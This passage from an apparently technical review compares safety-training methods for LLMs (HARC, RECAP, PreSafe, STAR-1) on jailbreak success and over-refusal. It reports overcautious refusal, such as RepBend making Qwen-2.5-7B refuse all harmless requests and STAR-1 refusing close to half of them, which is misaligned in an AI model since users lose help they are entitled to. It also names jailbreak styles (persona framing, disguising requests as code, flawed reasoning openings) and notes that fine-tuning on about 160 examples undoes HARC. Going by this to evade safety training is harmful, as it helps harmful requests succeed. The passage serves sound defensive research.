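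Yong and Bach's training examples contained only plain harmful requests, so their tests against attacks measure whether the repair carries over to requests unlike the training data. In the repaired s1.1-7B, the success rate of WildJailbreak requests fell from 90.7% to 19.7%, and three kinds of attack succeeded on 14% to 17% of StrongREJECT requests. The repair did carry over, but it left a clear weakness. A comparison with Llama models suggests that more examples of the same kind wouldn't remove it. WildJailbreak requests succeeded 24.6% of the time against a Llama model trained on 50 STAR-1 examples and 21.4% of the time against one trained on the whole set.

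By contrast, the WildJailbreak results for Cliff-as-a-Judge (6.0% in both models) come from the same collection as its training examples, so they are weak evidence of how well the training works against unfamiliar attacks.

Neither study reports over-refusal. This is a serious omission for Yong and Bach in particular, because the full STAR-1 set is known to cause it. They already had suitable requests for measuring it in the 100 XSTest questions they used to compute their directions.

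The repaired model's activations fit the same pattern. At the end of the prompt, they projected less strongly onto the compliance direction than those of the original s1.1-7B. This explains why the repaired model refuses more, but a model that had become more reluctant to help with anything would show the same change. Many of its safe answers still followed an excuse for complying, so the training examples didn't repair the reasoning in those traces, but they seem to have made the answer depend less on it.

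Yin and colleagues did not rerun their probe after training, although that would have been an easy way to see whether the cliff had disappeared.

### Tying recognition to refusal

Persona framing lowers the refusal signal in Llama-3.1-8B, but harm recognition stays readable. Chua and colleagues designed HARC (Harmfulness-And-Refusal Coupling) to keep the two linked. They tested it on chat models, not reasoning models.

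HARC measures how closely the activation at the end of the request points along the harmfulness direction, and how closely the activation at the end of the template points along the refusal direction. Both measures are cosine similarities, *a* for harm and *b* for refusal. For a harmful request, training minimises

max(0, *m* − *a*) + max(0, *m* − *b*),

where *m* is the target that both should reach. Suppose the target is 0.5 and a persona prompt has *a* = 0.6 and *b* = 0.1. The harm term is 0 and the refusal term is 0.4, so training pushes up the refusal signal until it reaches 0.5. For a harmless request, the penalty is max(0, *a*) + max(0, *b*), which pushes both signals down to zero. HARC applies the same penalties to the first 32 tokens of the answer, where harm recognition often returns. Two further terms train the model to write refusals to harmful requests and keep its answers to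 harmless ones close to the original model's.

The training requests were plain, so all four attacks in the test were unfamiliar. The table gives average attack success over those attacks, with over-refusal on XSTest:

| Model | Training | Attack success | Over-refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | none | 43.0% | 10.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | refusals only | 15.7% | 23.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | HARC | 9.2% | 3.5% |
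| Qwen-2.5-7B | none | 63.2% | 9.1% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | refusals only | 25.7% | 33.9% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | RepBend | 1.9% | 100% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | HARC | 13.3% | 2.6% |

RepBend, an earlier method that also reshapes activations, made Qwen-2.5-7B behave like the hypothetical Model A, which refuses everything. HARC lowered both error rates on these tests, with almost no change in average ability. It also did much better than fine-tuning on refusals with the same data. However, HARC also includes a term that preserves answers to harmless requests, which fine-tuning on refusals lacks, and that term could explain much of the lower over-refusal.

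Disguising a harmful request as code still worked 29% of the time in Llama after HARC training, compared with 35% before. Chua and colleagues expected this, since HARC amplifies a harm signal that already exists and these prompts barely produce one. They did not test HARC against attackers who know about it. Someone with access to the weights can undo the training by fine-tuning on about 160 harmful examples.

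Of the six repairs, HARC has the most thorough analysis of the trained model's internals. The harmfulness and refusal directions became more similar in the trained layers and in later layers, and prompts with persona framing or rewording now scored high on both. But training optimised these quantities, so the increases are expected.

The formula also does not make refusal depend on recognition, because it adds two separate penalties, and the refusal penalty is the same whether *a* is 0.6 or 0. A model could reduce both by learning to raise each signal in response to a different cue. To show that the two signals are coupled, researchers would have to lower the harm signal in the trained model and check whether the refusal signal also falls.

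### Recovering from flawed reasoning

The last repair addresses models' tendency to follow whatever reasoning is already in their trace. In *Large Reasoning Models Learn Better Alignment from Flawed Thinking*, Peng, Chen and colleagues (2025) first measured how strong this tendency is by making models continue from the first 200 words of another model's trace. In four distilled DeepSeek models, the average share of safe answers on StrongREJECT dropped from 58% to 37% when the opening came from the least safe model in the family. With an opening from the safest model, the average for the four smaller models rose from 44% to 64%. Qwen3-4B-Thinking, which gave safe answers 95% of the time on its own, gave fewer with either opening.

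Their training method, RECAP, deliberately uses such openings. For some harmful requests, the trace begins with another model's unsafe reasoning, and for some harmless ones, it begins with reasoning from a model that refuses too much. The model being trained writes the rest of the trace and an answer, and the reward depends only on the request and the answer.

Training compares several responses to the same request. Each response gets the score

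(reward − average reward) / standard deviation of the rewards.

Suppose four responses start from the same unsafe opening. One overrides it and refuses, for a reward of 1, and the other three give harmful answers and get 0. The average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so the refusal gets a normalized score of +1.7 and the others get −0.6 each. Training makes the refusal more likely and the harmful answers less likely. Training excludes the opening's tokens, so the model never learns to write the flawed reasoning itself.

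Peng and colleagues trained R1 8B and the 14-billion-parameter R1 model on 1,000 harmful requests, 1,000 harmless ones that models tend to refuse, and 3,000 mathematics problems. Compared with the same reinforcement learning without flawed openings, this training raised safety scores by an average of 12.3% on plain harmful requests and 21.0% on attacks. It also raised helpfulness on harmless requests by 7.8%, and mathematics scores held up. The training included no attack prompts, so the safety gain extended to a type of prompt the models had not been trained on. The models also stayed safe under attacks designed against this training, including repeated attempts to reset their reasoning.

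These results are the hardest to explain as extra refusals, because a model that refused more would lose reward on the harmless requests. But the design always pairs unsafe openings with harmful requests and over-cautious openings with harmless ones, so a model could earn high rewards by contradicting its opening without judging the request. The models probably learned more than this, because they also improved on requests with no injected opening. A direct test would pair harmful requests with cautious openings and harmless requests with helpful ones, since a model that had only learned to contradict its opening would get both wrong.

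Peng and colleagues report that the trained models stop to reconsider their reasoning more often, but they counted this in the text of the trace and did not measure activations. A simple next step would be to remove the sentences in which the model reconsiders from the trace. If the harmful answer returns, those sentences were preventing it.

### Why the claims of a better trade-off differ

At first sight, several of these repairs contradict Ri and colleagues, who found little improvement on both error rates. They did not test any of the six, and the studies behind them used different models and different harmless requests:

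| Repair | Models | Harmless requests tested | Change in over-refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| PreSafe | R1, Qwen3 and Skywork | ordinary instructions | −6 to +7 points |
| SafeToken | R1 7B, R1 8B, Qwen3-8B | sound dangerous | +6 to +24 points |
| Cliff-as-a-Judge | R1 7B, R1 8B | none | unknown |
| 50 examples | s1.1-7B, a Llama model | none | unknown |
| HARC | Llama and Qwen chat models | two over-refusal tests | −7 to +1 points |
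| RECAP | R1 8B, R1 14B | often refused by mistake | helpfulness up 7.8% |

For SafeToken, the table gives the change in XSTest errors, which can include compliance with the harmful requests in that set.

PreSafe's result is weaker than it looks because it was measured on ordinary instructions, which give a model little reason to refuse. A model trained with PreSafe might answer nearly all of them and still refuse to explain how to kill a frozen process. The baseline is also odd, because Qwen3-8B supposedly refused 11.8% of these instructions before PreSafe training but only 6.0% of the much riskier-sounding requests that Ri and colleagues used. The automated judge may have counted some other kind of answer as a refusal.

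Harmful requests differ just as much. Both Ri and colleagues and *First Token Matters* tested STAR-1 and the added safety sentence on Qwen3-8B, so the two studies allow a direct comparison:

| Defence on Qwen3-8B | Attack success, harder requests | Over-refusal, same study | Attack success, StrongREJECT | Errors on XSTest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 86.9% | 6.0% | 5.8% | 1.6% |
| Safety sentence | 68.2% | 13.5% | 0.3% | 6.0% |
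| STAR-1 | 41.0% | 45.5% | 0.0% | 44.8% |

The first two columns of figures come from Ri and colleagues. On StrongREJECT, adding one sentence appears to stop almost all harmful compliance, with only a small increase in refusals of harmless requests. With the same sentence, the model still complies with two thirds of the harder requests. The studies report nearly the same refusal rates for STAR-1, which makes Qwen3-8B refuse close to half of the harmless requests that sound dangerous. A claim of a better trade-off therefore depends heavily on which harmful requests are used in the test, and almost any defence can look good if it is tested only on StrongREJECT.

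The starting model matters too. Most of the six repairs began with models that had little safety training or had lost it, such as the R1 models and s1.1-7B, and these have more room to improve on harmful requests. The worst results for STAR-1 and RAPO came from GPT-OSS-20B, which already had a trained safety check that further training could weaken. Three of the six repairs, HARC, RECAP and PreSafe, have evidence of improvement on both harmful and harmless requests. The main tests of HARC and RECAP used none of the four models that Ri and colleagues studied. PreSafe reduced both harmful compliance and over-refusal in Qwen3-8B, which is one of those four, and in Qwen3-4B. However, the harmless requests in its tests were only ordinary instructions, and over-refusal rose in the other four models trained with PreSafe.

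Even an improvement on both sides would leave open whether the check had become more causal. The necessity score, described earlier, could answer that if researchers measured it before and after a repair. They would lower the harm signal to the level of a harmless request and count refusals of harmful requests. These invented rates show two ways in which the same repair could succeed:

| Model | Refusals | Refusals with harm signal lowered | Necessity |
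|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 40% | 10% | 0.75 |
| After training, stronger check | 95% | 15% | 0.84 |
| After training, added refusals | 95% | 80% | 0.16 |

Both trained models refuse 95% of harmful requests, but most refusals by the model in the last row no longer depend on the harm signal. They might come from a second way of recognising harm or from a general reluctance to answer. Testing the model on the harmless partner of each request would distinguish the two, because only a generally reluctant model would refuse those as well.
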